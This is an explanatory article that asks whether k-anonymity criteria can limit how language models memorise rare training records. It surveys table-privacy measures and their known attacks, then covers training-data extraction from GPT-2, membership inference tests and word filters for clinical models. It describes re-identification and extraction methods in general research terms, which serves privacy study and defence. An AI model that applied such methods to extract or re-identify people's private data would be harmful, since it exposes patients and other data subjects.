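# Can k-anonymity criteria bound how language models memorise rare training records?

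## What do k-anonymity and memorisation mean?

k-anonymity is a privacy standard for tables of personal data. A hospital that wants to release such a table removes the names, then blurs details such as age and postcode until every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others on those details. The hospital chooses the number k. The computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney set out the standard in 1998.

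Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from a large body of text to predict how text continues. Memorisation is when a model can reproduce parts of that text word for word, which sometimes include a phone number or a sentence about one patient. k-anonymity protects people by hiding each of them among others. The same rule could be applied to training text by letting a model learn only what occurs in the data of at least k people. Whether this would protect anyone depends on what k-anonymity counts and on how a model comes to reveal text.

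### Records that look alike

In a table of personal data, each row is a record describing one person and each column is an attribute. Removing names does not make the table anonymous, because the remaining details can still match a record to a person. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, showed this with insurance data on about 135,000 Massachusetts state employees and their families. The state's insurance purchaser believed the data was anonymous, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars and compared it with the insurance data. Six people on the list had Governor William Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his postal district, so his birth date, sex and postcode were enough to identify his medical records. Sweeney had earlier estimated from 1990 census data that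 the combination of birth date, sex and five-digit postcode was probably unique for 87 per cent of the US population.

Each of those details is a quasi-identifier, an attribute that does not name a person but can single one out in combination with others. Records with identical quasi-identifier values form an equivalence class. In *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information*, Samarati and Sweeney call a table k-anonymous when every equivalence class has at least k members. Data holders usually achieve this by generalising, which means replacing exact values with broader ones, and by deleting the values that still stand out. In *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, El Emam, Paton and colleagues (2011) illustrate generalisation with a small example from their work on Canadian hospital data. Their sample table has five men born in 1967, and widening the birth year to a five-year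 band increases the class to eight.

The six invented records below become 3-anonymous when the hospital puts ages into ten-year bands and hides the last digit of the postcode.

| Record | Exact age | Exact postcode | Released age | Released postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4021 | 30–39 | 402* | asthma |
| 2 | 34 | 4027 | 30–39 | 402* | fracture |
| 3 | 38 | 4025 | 30–39 | 402* | diabetes |
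| 4 | 52 | 4112 | 50–59 | 411* | migraine |
| 5 | 55 | 4118 | 50–59 | 411* | asthma |
| 6 | 57 | 4119 | 50–59 | 411* | hypertension |

With exact values, every record is alone in its class. Banding the ages or shortening the postcodes alone would not change this, because all six ages and all six postcodes differ. Doing both gives two classes of three. Somebody who knows that a neighbour is in the table, is 34 and lives in postcode 4027 could find the neighbour's diagnosis from the exact values. In the released version, the neighbour could be any of the first three records, so a guess has a one in three chance of being right. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, state the general guarantee that the risk of re-identifying any record is at most 1/k, and they favour a probabilistic variant defined by this limit.

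The ceiling holds only if the table has at most one record per person, which Samarati and Sweeney assume. Suppose records 1 to 3 were visits by the same patient. The released table would still show three matching rows and pass a check that counts rows, but all three would be the neighbour's. This problem is easy to fix in a table but much more worrying in a collection of documents, where one person may appear any number of times.

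*Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (Boudewijn, Panfilo and colleagues, 2023) points out that k-anonymity is a property of a dataset, not of the algorithm that produced it. Anyone with the table and a list of its quasi-identifiers can check it by counting the rows that share the same quasi-identifier values. A language model can't be checked this way because it has probabilities rather than rows.

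### How a model assigns probability to text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The patient was discharged", it might give "home" a probability of 0.4, "on" 0.2, and "giraffe" almost 0. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

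The probability of a whole sequence comes from multiplying the steps. Let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the tokens of a continuation. Its generation probability after a given prompt is

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The product shrinks quickly unless the model is nearly certain at every step. If every factor is 0.9, a ten-token continuation has a generation probability of about 0.35 and a fifty-token one about 0.005. Raise each factor to 0.99 and the fifty-token figure becomes 0.61. A researcher who can see the model's probabilities need not wait for the text to turn up: it is enough to feed in the known text and read off the factor at each position.

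The generation probability also depends on how the software picks tokens, so it means little unless the method is stated. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sampling from the whole vocabulary, sampling from a fixed number of the most probable tokens (40 in its experiments), and always taking the most probable token. The last method is deterministic, so one continuation has probability 1 and every other has probability 0.

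The chance of seeing a sequence also grows with the number of attempts. If each independent attempt generates it with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. At q = 0.005, about 600 attempts give a 95 per cent chance. At q = 10⁻²¹, the same chance requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which Cooper and colleagues calculate would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second.

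### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a training sequence if it gives that sequence a higher probability than it would have without training on it. A high generation probability alone does not show memorisation, because any competent model will finish "Please do not hesitate to contact" with "us", regardless of which correspondence it trained on.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of difference directly in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, using next-token accuracy instead of probability. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. They scored each document by taking the average accuracy on it of models trained on that document and subtracting the average accuracy of models that were not. An old news item in capital letters about employment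 discrimination scored 0.65. A notice about stock options scored 0.04, because the collection held near-copies with a different company and figures, and models not trained on the notice had learnt the wording from those copies.

The low score means only that the one document made little difference; the models could still have learned the notice. The gap would presumably have been much wider if the researchers had removed all the near-copies together. So "without having trained on that sequence" has to mean without any of its copies, and anyone making a claim about memorisation should specify whether the comparison leaves out one document, one person's documents, or every occurrence.

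Nobody retrains a large commercial model 400 times, so researchers usually compare text the model trained on with similar text it cannot have seen instead. Cooper and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training data and 5,000 from later entries, dated 2024, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones, so predictable wording could explain roughly a quarter of the apparent successes on the training passages. With 50-token endings, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so chance could explain hardly any of the successes.

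This is why the length of a match matters. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as the field's usual minimum for saying that a model has reproduced training data from memory. Even a long match is not evidence of memorisation if the prompt contains the text, because a chatbot asked to repeat a sentence copies it from the prompt.

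Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a memorised sequence in its output. Cooper and colleagues distinguish this from memorisation, which is a property of the model itself. Outputs alone can lead a reader to badly underestimate how much a model has memorised. In testing Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, they counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a later book by the same author, excluding quotations from older sources. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the novel, but only 12.3 per cent was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

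In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a text and only wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues define this task as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a text from the training data or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must say which kind of text it is. Most attacks compute a score, such as how well the model predicts the text, and classify the text as training data if the score passes a threshold.

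Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that the attacker correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts that the attacker flags by mistake. If an attacker tests 1,000 texts of each kind and flags 50 of the training texts and one of the others, the rates are 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Average accuracy can hide the difference between a dangerous attack and a harmless one. One attack might identify 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guess at random for the rest, while another is right 50.05 per cent of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. Carlini and colleagues, who give this example, therefore measure how many training texts an attack finds while its false-positive rate stays very low.

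Revealing that a text was in the training data, which Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez call membership disclosure, can harm a patient if every letter in the data came from an HIV clinic. They distinguish it from identity disclosure, where an attacker works out whose record is whose, and from attribute disclosure, where the attacker learns a confidential value such as a diagnosis. Plain k-anonymity limits identity disclosure. A model that reproduces a patient's letter discloses attributes, and usually the patient's identity as well.

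*TRAP* (2026), a paper on private text in language models, groups memorisation measures and both kinds of attack into one family because each compares the model's probability for a text with some reference. Extraction also depends on the prompt, the method of picking tokens and the number of attempts. None of these quantities is a count of similar records.

### A hospital's letters

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on 10,000 discharge letters from 8,000 patients. Three pieces of text in these letters differ in how often they occur and in whose letters. The template sentence "Please contact your family doctor if symptoms return" appears in 5,000 letters, each for a different patient. An identical block with one patient's name and address appears in all 40 of that patient's letters. A sentence about a rare diagnosis appears in only one letter.

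The document count of a sequence is the number of training documents that contain it, and its person count is the number of distinct people whose data contains it.

| Sequence | Document count | Person count |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentence | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Address block | 40 | 1 |
| Sentence about the rare diagnosis | 1 | 1 |

With k set at 10, the address block passes if the rule counts documents but fails if it counts people. Extraction research has an established term, k-eidetic memorisation, that is based on the number of training examples rather than people. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) restates the definition as an extractable string that appears in at most k training examples.

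Real medical notes show the same mixture on a larger scale. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of US family practices. They prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth and the details of the latest appointment, and collected the passages it copied from that patient's notes. They then searched the training set for the same passages in other patients' notes. Of these passages, 45 per cent appeared in the notes of more than one patient, and 4.9 per cent appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. Template text, such as section headings and stock lists of symptoms the patient does not have, made up 36 per cent of the copied tokens.

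Like the address block, a private detail in medical records can be repeated many times within one person's file, because doctors often copy text from one note to the next. Of the passages the model copied that were clinically revealing and belonged to a single patient, 37.5 per cent appeared in several of that patient's notes. The exact shares come from one model and one set of records, all from patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, but a passage can clearly have a high document count and a person count of one.

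When k records in a table match and each belongs to a different person, the chance of re-identification is at most 1/k. If the hospital trains its model only on sequences that appear in at least k documents, or in at least k people's records, does that minimum also limit the probability that the model reveals a sequence, or the probability that an attacker can correctly tell that the model trained on it?

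## How do k-anonymity and its variants measure risk in a table, and where do they fail?

The 1/k limit holds for one kind of attacker with one goal. If the attacker knows less or has a different goal, the risk from the same table is different, and sometimes much higher. It helps to see how much the limit covers in a table, where the counts are at least clear, before applying it to language models.

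### One class, three risks

Suppose a hospital releases a table in which five records have the same quasi-identifier values (female, aged 40 to 49, living in one particular postal district). Each record belongs to a different woman. The district has 50 women of that age.

An attacker who knows that a particular woman is in the table has a 1/5 chance of picking her record. *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering* calls this prosecutor risk, and uses the term journalist risk when the attacker doesn't know whether the target is in the table. That attacker has to consider all 50 women, so the chance that a given record belongs to the target is 1/50. This equals the 5/50 chance that she is in the table multiplied by the 1/5 chance of then picking her record.

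k-anonymity limits the first risk. A variant called k-map limits the second by requiring every combination of quasi-identifier values in the table to match at least k people in the population. This class is only 5-anonymous, but it satisfies k-map for any k up to 50.

A third attacker wants to know only whether the woman is in the table. The probability that she is in it is 5/50, or 10 per cent. *Hiding the Presence of Individuals from Shared Databases* (Nergiz, Atzori and Clifton, 2007) proposed δ-presence to measure this risk. The data holder sets a lower and an upper limit, and the probability of being in the private table must lie between them for everyone on a public list of the population.

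| Measure | What the attacker tries to do | Risk in this class | Population count needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity | Find the record of a woman known to be in the table | 1/5 | No |
| k-map | Find the record of a woman who may not be in the table | 1/50 | Yes |
| δ-presence | Work out whether a woman is in the table | 5/50 | Yes |

All three figures assume that the attacker has no side information, meaning prior knowledge about a person or text, that distinguishes the women. If the table lists admission dates and the attacker knows when the target went into hospital, the attacker can sometimes narrow five candidates to one. The two population figures also treat all 50 women as equally likely to have been patients, which is wrong if the neighbours know that one of them has a chronic illness. These two figures also require a reliable count of the population, which hospitals seldom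 have. In his doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Damien Desfontaines points out that nobody can compute δ-presence exactly without such data, and that k-map has the same problem.

The thesis also gives an example of a harmful release that satisfies both k-anonymity and k-map with k at 5. Five people aged 10 to 19 from one postcode take part in an HIV drug trial, and the postcode has exactly five residents of that age. Anyone who knows the local population can therefore tell that all five residents are in the trial and have HIV. Widening the age band to 10 to 39 raises the matching local population to 20 and lowers the probability of membership to 25 per cent. The class contains five records with either age band, so k-anonymity doesn't reflect the lower risk.

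The acceptable probability that a person is in the table depends on what somebody could do with that information. Nergiz and colleagues worked out a limit for an employer who might avoid hiring people with diabetes. They put the cost of the disease at about $10,000 a year per person and assumed that an employer would ignore an expected difference of $100. The table could then raise the employer's estimate that an applicant has diabetes by at most one percentage point above the US population rate of 7 per cent. For a table covering about 4 per cent of the population, this limited the probability of membership to about 5 per cent. They also set a lower limit of about 2 per cent, because an employer could otherwise select applicants who were clearly not in the table.

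### Keeping the limit without matching records

Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer (2012), in *Probabilistic k-anonymity through microaggregation and data swapping*, dropped the requirement that records look alike and kept the limit on re-identification. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez give the definition of the result, probabilistic k-anonymity, as follows. Let D′ be the released table, A the method that produced it and E any outside list of named people. For every such list and every person on it,

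P(the attacker links the person to the right record | D′, A, E) ≤ 1/k

One way to meet this is to put similar records into groups of at least k and randomly shuffle the quasi-identifier values within each group. Take the three patients in their thirties from the table in the previous section, who had asthma, a fracture and diabetes. The hospital could publish their exact ages and postcodes but assign them at random to the three diagnoses. No two rows would match, so counting matching rows would put every record in a class of its own, yet the 34-year-old neighbour would be equally likely to have any of the three diagnoses. Average ages would also stay exact, unlike with ten-year bands.

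The hospital still has to choose the right quasi-identifiers, because an attacker who already knows about the neighbour's broken leg can find the row with the fracture. The release is also harder to check, because a shuffled table can look the same as an unshuffled one, so an auditor has to know how the hospital made the table. But a limit on a probability makes sense even where there are no rows to count, so this version is easier to restate for a language model. Boudewijn and colleagues describe a related criterion for synthetic data, (k,γ)-plausible deniability, which requires that at least k real records could have produced a given synthetic record with similar probability.

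### Learning the diagnosis without finding the record

Suppose all five women in the class have diabetes. The attacker still has only a 1/5 chance of picking the right woman's record, but learns that she has diabetes because all five records list it. This is the homogeneity problem. Raising k does not remove it, because the attacker would learn the same thing from a class of 500 women who all had diabetes.

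Two extensions of k-anonymity put conditions on the sensitive values within each class. The simpler one, l-diversity, requires at least l "well-represented" values. In its simplest form, this means l different values, so a class of five people who all have diabetes fails when l is 2. But a varied class can reveal more than a uniform one. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez describe a table in which 99 per cent of people test negative for a disease. A class with equal numbers of positives and negatives is as diverse as possible, but an attacker who places someone in it can raise their estimate of that person's chance of having the disease from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Values can also differ without hiding much, as when a class contains four nearly identical incomes.

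The other extension, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive value in each class to differ from its distribution in the whole table by at most t. In the disease example, 50 per cent of the class and 1 per cent of the table are positive, a distance of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any t below 0.49 would rule out the class. A small t therefore prevents skewed classes, but it also hides the links between age, place and illness that researchers want to study, because every class must resemble the whole table. A large t allows an attacker to learn a lot.

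### Singling out by a rare description

*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) turns European data protection law's idea of singling a person out into a mathematical test. The attacker sees a release and writes down a condition, called a predicate, such as "born on 15 March and speaks Dutch". The predicate isolates a record if exactly one row of the original data, which the attacker has never seen, satisfies it.

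Forbidding isolation altogether would be impossible, because anybody can isolate a row by luck. Suppose the table describes n people drawn independently from a population, and each satisfies the condition with probability w. For exactly one to satisfy it, one of the n must do so, which has probability w, and the other n − 1 must not, which has probability (1 − w)^(n−1). Any of the n people could be the one, so

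P(exactly one match) = n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1)

This probability is largest when w = 1/n. The first two factors then cancel, leaving (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as n grows. With 365 people, "born on 15 March" isolates somebody about 37 per cent of the time, even if the data holder publishes nothing.

If only one person in a million satisfies the condition, the formula gives a much lower chance, about 0.04 per cent for the same 365 people. Cohen and Nissim imagine an attacker who names a vegan, Dutch-speaking concert pianist born on 15 March and is right 10 per cent of the time. That is well below 37 per cent but far more often than guessing could achieve, so the release must have revealed something. They therefore count isolation as an attack only when the attacker succeeds much more often than chance would allow for a condition that rare. If the threshold were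 37 per cent for every condition, a method that published one person's full record a fifth of the time would pass.

k-anonymity fails the test because of the detail it tries to preserve. In a table with many columns, the published description of a class can be very specific. Say it fits one person in ten million but matches five of the 10,000 records in the table. This is no coincidence, since the software wrote the description after seeing what those five records had in common. The attacker now adds an arbitrary condition on the details that the release hides, chosen so that about one person in five meets it. Cohen and Nissim do this with a random function that turns the hidden details into a number, and the attacker doesn't need to know any of the details. By the same formula, with n = 5 and w = 1/5, the extra condition isolates one of the five 41 per cent of the time. The combined description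 fits one person in 50 million, and a blind guess that specific would isolate somebody in the table about 0.02 per cent of the time.

Some methods describe a class by its lowest and highest incomes, say 41,237 to 58,902, and so publish two people's exact incomes. l-diversity and t-closeness are open to the same attacks because both still publish a description of each class.

The attack doesn't reveal anyone's name, and the attacker can't tell whether a particular attempt has worked. The five published records remain identical, so the 1/k limit on linking them to people still holds. But the attack disproves the broader claim that being one of k matching records prevents a person from being singled out.

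Differential privacy passes this test because it limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. If an attacker can reliably use a release to find a very rare condition that matches a row, the condition must depend on that row. Under differential privacy, the release would have been almost as likely if a stranger's record had replaced the row, and a condition based on the release would match that stranger, whose record was not used, only by a rare accident. Cohen and Nissim prove that the attacker's success rate therefore stays within a constant factor of chance, apart from a negligible amount.

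They regard passing the test as necessary for anonymity but not sufficient. A single exact count, such as the number of diabetics in the table, passes, but a modest collection of exact counts can together isolate a row almost every time. Their proofs also assume that the records are drawn independently from one population, which is not true of members of the same family, for example.

### Recovering what the release hid

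k-anonymity can fail even when the data holder treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier, a precaution often cited in its defence. Cohen (2022) proved this in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* with an attack called downcoding, which uses knowledge of the kind of data in the released table to recover hidden detail. The attack works on tables produced by software that hides no more detail than k-anonymity requires.

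Suppose k is 2, and two matching records both have the answer to "high income?" blanked out. If the answers had been the same, the records would have matched already and the software would not have blanked them. So one answer was yes and the other no. Cohen constructed data distributions and schemes for generalising values in which such inferences accumulate. In one construction, the attacker partly undoes the generalisation of every value in every record, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The same technique singles out many people at once, almost without error, whereas the earlier attack had about a 37 per cent chance of singling out each person.

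Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that hardly anyone uses software of this kind. Finding the least damaging generalisation is computationally hard, so practical tools hide more than they need to, and they often also delete or average values, which nobody can reverse. They add that probabilistic k-anonymity excludes reversible methods by definition. Cohen concedes that the distributions are specially constructed and that none of the software packages the paper lists is known to guarantee minimal hiding. Downcoding is therefore poor evidence that ordinary releases are being reversed, but it proves that a k-anonymous table can be unsafe even when every attribute is treated as a quasi-identifier. The number of matching records is therefore not enough to guarantee privacy.

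Cohen's other attack used real data, the records of 476,532 students that Harvard and MIT had published from their online course platform, EdX. Experts had made the records 5-anonymous to comply with US law on student records, but they had checked 17 sets of quasi-identifiers separately. One set was the list of courses a student took, and each of the others combined gender, birth year and country with activity in a single course. When Cohen combined the sets, 7.1 per cent of students were unique and 15.3 per cent were in groups smaller than five. Some of these students had not given their gender or birth year, so they might have matched others if the gaps were filled in. Without such doubtful cases, 1.9 per cent were still unique.

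An employer would not need all of that information. Cohen took 135 students who stood out by their course certificates and at most one demographic detail, searched for them on LinkedIn, and found three, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95 per cent. All three had enrolled in a course and failed to finish it, which their profiles did not mention. The search found few students, but it required only time and a $119.95 subscription.

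### Why almost every long record is unique

Many EdX students were unique on the combined sets because each extra attribute multiplies the number of possible records. A yes-or-no attribute doubles it, so ten allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow more than a million. In a table of 10,000 records whose attributes are independent and evenly split, each record has nearly ten exact matches on average when there are ten attributes. With twenty, about 99 per cent of the records are unique.

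Real attributes are neither independent nor evenly split, which slows the effect but doesn't stop it. Cohen cites a figure that census block, age and sex alone made 44 per cent of the US population unique in 2010. Boudewijn and colleagues cite a finding that fifteen attributes can re-identify more than 99 per cent of a population.

Text has far more than fifteen columns. A discharge letter is like a record with one column for every word in the language, marked present or absent, even before considering word order. If a doctor has just two equally likely ways to phrase each of twenty points, there are about a million possible letters. Two letters will rarely match in full unless someone copied one from the other or both consist entirely of template text.

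Forcing records to match would destroy most of their content. Five records picked at random agree on an evenly split yes-or-no attribute with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, so making them identical means hiding about fifteen in every sixteen such attributes. Grouping similar records first reduces the loss, but only if similar records exist. *Proposal and Assessment of a De-Identification Strategy to Enhance Anonymity* applied k-anonymity to a medical database with k set to just 3, and removed some free-text fields because the software could not anonymise them. It warned that free text would probably contain unique values even after proper anonymisation, making the criterion hard to meet.

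### Counting the people an attacker cannot rule out

Even if no two documents match, we can ask how many people a document could plausibly be about. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) measures this for released texts and describes the result as a single-document counterpart of the group of matching records in k-anonymity.

The auditor chooses an attacker, such as a search program that may get clues from a language model, and a pool of candidates with a short profile of each. The attacker gives every candidate a probability of being the person in the document. The auditor runs the attack on documents whose subjects are known. For each one, the auditor adds up the probabilities of the true person and of everyone the attacker ranked at least as high. A low total means the attacker gave little probability to candidates ranked above the true person. With 100 such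 documents and a target of 95 per cent, the 96th smallest total becomes the cut-off. For a new document, the auditor goes down the attacker's ranking and keeps every candidate whose running total is within the cut-off. This set contains the true person at least 95 per cent of the time on average, provided that the new documents resemble the earlier ones and the true person is in the pool.

Huang and colleagues tried this on 1,268 court cases, on 500 biographies with 1,000 candidates, and on blog posts. These are some of their results at the 95 per cent setting:

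| Text | What the attacker has | Median size of candidate set | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | Basic case metadata | 1,268 | 5.2% |
| Court cases | Keywords for each case | 1 | 97.3% |
| Biographies | Candidate profiles | 264 | 36.2% |
| Biographies | Profiles, plus clues from a small Llama model | 189 | 42.0% |
| Blog posts | One other post by each author | 222 | 8.7% |
| Blog posts | Ten other posts by each author | 176 | 20.9% |

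The court cases show most clearly how much the measured risk depends on the attacker's side information. Giving the attacker keywords instead of metadata reduced the candidates for each document from the entire pool to a median of one. Protecting quasi-identifiers more heavily raised that median to four, but the result varied with the confidence level the auditor required, from one at 90 per cent to 19 at 99 per cent.

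The guarantee also covers only the attacker that the auditor tested. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off for an attacker with ten posts per blogger, then applied it to an attacker with a single post. The sets contained the true author 83.5 per cent of the time instead of the intended 95 per cent.

The candidate sets measure a kind of effective anonymity, but their size is not equivalent to k. In a k-anonymous class, the attacker has no reason to prefer one matching record over another, whereas a candidate set is ranked, and the person at the top may be far more likely than the rest to be the subject. With a median of 264 candidates, a 1/k rule would suggest that the attacker identifies the subject of a biography about 0.4 per cent of the time, but the attacker's first guess was right in 36.2 per cent of cases.

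## What would a k-anonymity rule for a language model say?

A language model has no matching rows to count, so a hospital that wants a k-anonymity rule for one has to choose something else to count and decide what an attacker should be unable to tell apart. Researchers have proposed, mostly for other purposes, at least four quantities that the hospital could use.

| Approach | What to count | What should look alike |
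|---|---|---|
| Grade leaked text | Training documents that contain the text | Nothing |
| Filter the training data | Patients whose reports use a word | The patients who use it |
| Test each output | Real records that could have led to the output with similar probability | Those records, as possible sources |
| Rank a secret | Alternatives that the model rates at least as probable | The secret and its alternatives |

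### Grading leaked text by its rarity

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, introduced k-eidetic memorisation, named after the ability to recall something after seeing it once. They call a string s extractable if some prompt makes s the model's most probable continuation of that length. If X is the set of training examples, s is k-eidetic memorised when it is extractable and

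|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

The left-hand side is the document count of s. If an attacker could extract all three pieces of text from the hospital's letters, the sentence about the rare diagnosis would meet the definition even with k at 1, the address block only with k at 40 or more, and the template sentence only with k at 5,000 or more.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated 600,000 samples, checked 1,800 promising ones and confirmed that 604 contained memorised training text. Some of it was harmless, such as a standard software licence that occurs thousands of times on the web. But the model also reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document, and a random 87-character string that occurred ten times on a single page. That string is still 1-eidetic, because the definition is based on the number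 of documents containing it, not the number of occurrences. Carlini has since warned that facts about GPT-2 need not hold for larger and better models, though the definition doesn't depend on the model. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* applies the definition to a benchmark of 100-token passages that each occur once in the training data, so every successful extraction is 1-eidetic.

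A larger k is meant to give more protection in a table, but in k-eidetic memorisation k describes text that has already leaked, and a smaller k usually means a more troubling leak. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues say that no value of k separates harmful from harmless memorisation. The value can also mislead, because a repeated private detail such as the address block looks less troubling than it is.

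A rule based on the k-eidetic definition could say, for example, that nobody can extract a string found in fewer than ten training documents. To verify this, an auditor would have to show that no prompt extracts any such string. A single working prompt would prove a leak, but failed attempts are weak evidence of safety because small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how much text the model reproduces. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but gave 799 digits after "pi is 3.14159". *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes the definition as useful for unprompted memorisation but less useful for tightly bounding memorisation by prompting with training data.

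### Training only on words that several patients use

Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, apply a count before they train the model. They work with masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words in a passage. Hospitals mostly use such models to classify documents rather than write them. Boutet and colleagues took models that others had trained on general text and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on discharge summaries.

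Their software first lists the words that the model must never learn to predict. It uses a name-recognition program to find direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, then adds any word that appears in only one patient's reports. During training, it hides only words that are not on the list. The listed words stay visible to help the model predict the words around them.

Boutet and colleagues compare this to k-anonymity with k set to 2. Every word the model learns to predict occurs in the reports of at least two patients, so its prediction should not reveal which patient the word came from. The count also catches words that a name-recognition program misses, such as a misspelt surname, which usually occurs in only one patient's reports.

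In their data from 795 patients, 60 per cent of distinct words each appeared in only one patient's text. Half of the patients had more than 20 such words. Yet these words made up less than 3 per cent of the text, so the filter excludes most of the vocabulary while leaving nearly all of the text to learn from. The filter seems to have little effect on accuracy, since models trained with and without it got the same scores on two test tasks, identifying smokers and identifying illnesses related to obesity.

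To measure privacy, Boutet and colleagues ran a membership inference attack. The attacker counts how many of a patient's single-patient words the model predicts and flags the patient as part of the training data if the count passes a threshold. These are the shares of training patients that the attack correctly flagged for RoBERTa Large, the largest model they tested:

| Training method | At 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
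|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.6% | 31.09% | 49.34% |
| Direct identifiers removed | 21.5% | 26.63% | 45.54% |
| Word filter | 0.58% | 2.3% | 12.24% |

At 1 per cent false positives, random guessing would flag 1 per cent of the training patients, so the filter reduced the attack's success from 31 times chance to about twice chance. Removing names and other direct identifiers reduced it far less, which suggests that the single-patient words do expose patients. The strictest column shows no benefit from the filter over ordinary training, but this is probably weak evidence either way, because 0.1 per cent of 795 patients is less than one person.

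However, the attack is narrow. It looks for exactly the words that the filter stops the model from learning to predict, so it was likely to do badly. An attacker could instead use the probabilities the model gives to whole sentences. The phrase "transferred from prison after a suicide attempt" might describe only one patient even though every word in it, and perhaps every pair of neighbouring words, occurs in other patients' reports.

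Boutet and colleagues examined groups of words in an appendix. Counting pairs of words roughly doubled the number of identifiers per patient. Longer groups added few more, presumably because most of them already contained a unique word or pair. A filter on groups of up to three words gave a similar balance between privacy and accuracy. K-anonymity does not specify how long the groups should be, so their length remains a choice.

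Another appendix raises k to 5, again with similar results. But raising k adds words to the list of identifiers, and the privacy score in that test is the share of listed identifiers that the model never predicts. The scores for different values of k are therefore based on different lists, so the test can't show whether a k of 5 protects patients better than a k of 2 against the same attacker.

There is also some doubt about whether leaving the listed words visible as context is a minor risk, as Boutet and colleagues consider it. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned text-generating models to write follow-up plans from German discharge summaries, with patients' names in the input but never in the text the models had to produce. They then gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a name and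 checked whether it continued with any name from the dataset. A Llama model with three billion parameters did this 945 times before fine-tuning and 4,803 times afterwards. This shows that a model can pick up names it never had to predict, but it doesn't refute Boutet and colleagues, because some other models showed no increase and masked models may behave differently.

Boutet and colleagues describe their method as a practical step "without formal guarantees". The count limits which words the model is trained to predict, and they tested how this affected one attack on a small dataset.

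### Testing each output against possible sources

A rule could also apply to a system's output. Bindschaedler, Shokri and Gunter (2017), in *Plausible Deniability for Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis*, designed (k,γ)-plausible deniability for synthetic tables, whose artificial records should have the same statistical patterns as the real ones. Their generator, M, starts from a real record, called the seed, keeps some of its values and draws new ones for the rest, using patterns learned from other records.

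Suppose M turns the seed d₁ into the synthetic record y. The data holder may release y only if the dataset contains at least k − 1 other records, d₂ to dₖ, such that for every pair i and j among the k records

1/γ ≤ P(y = M(dᵢ)) / P(y = M(dⱼ)) ≤ γ

The parameter γ is at least 1, and a value close to 1 makes the rule stricter. Suppose k is 3, γ is 2, and three real records would have produced y with probabilities of 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008. No probability is more than twice another, so y passes. A fourth record that would have produced y with probability 0.001 doesn't count towards k. If fewer than k records qualify, the software discards y and tries again.

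Unlike k-anonymity, plausible deniability works even when nearly every real record is different. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a US census survey with about 1.5 million usable records and only 11 attributes. Even so, 68.4 per cent of the records were unique, so a k-anonymous version would have required a lot of blurring. Under plausible deniability, only the synthetic records have to pass a test, so the real ones can stay as they are. In one setting, more than half of the candidate synthetic records passed with k at 100.

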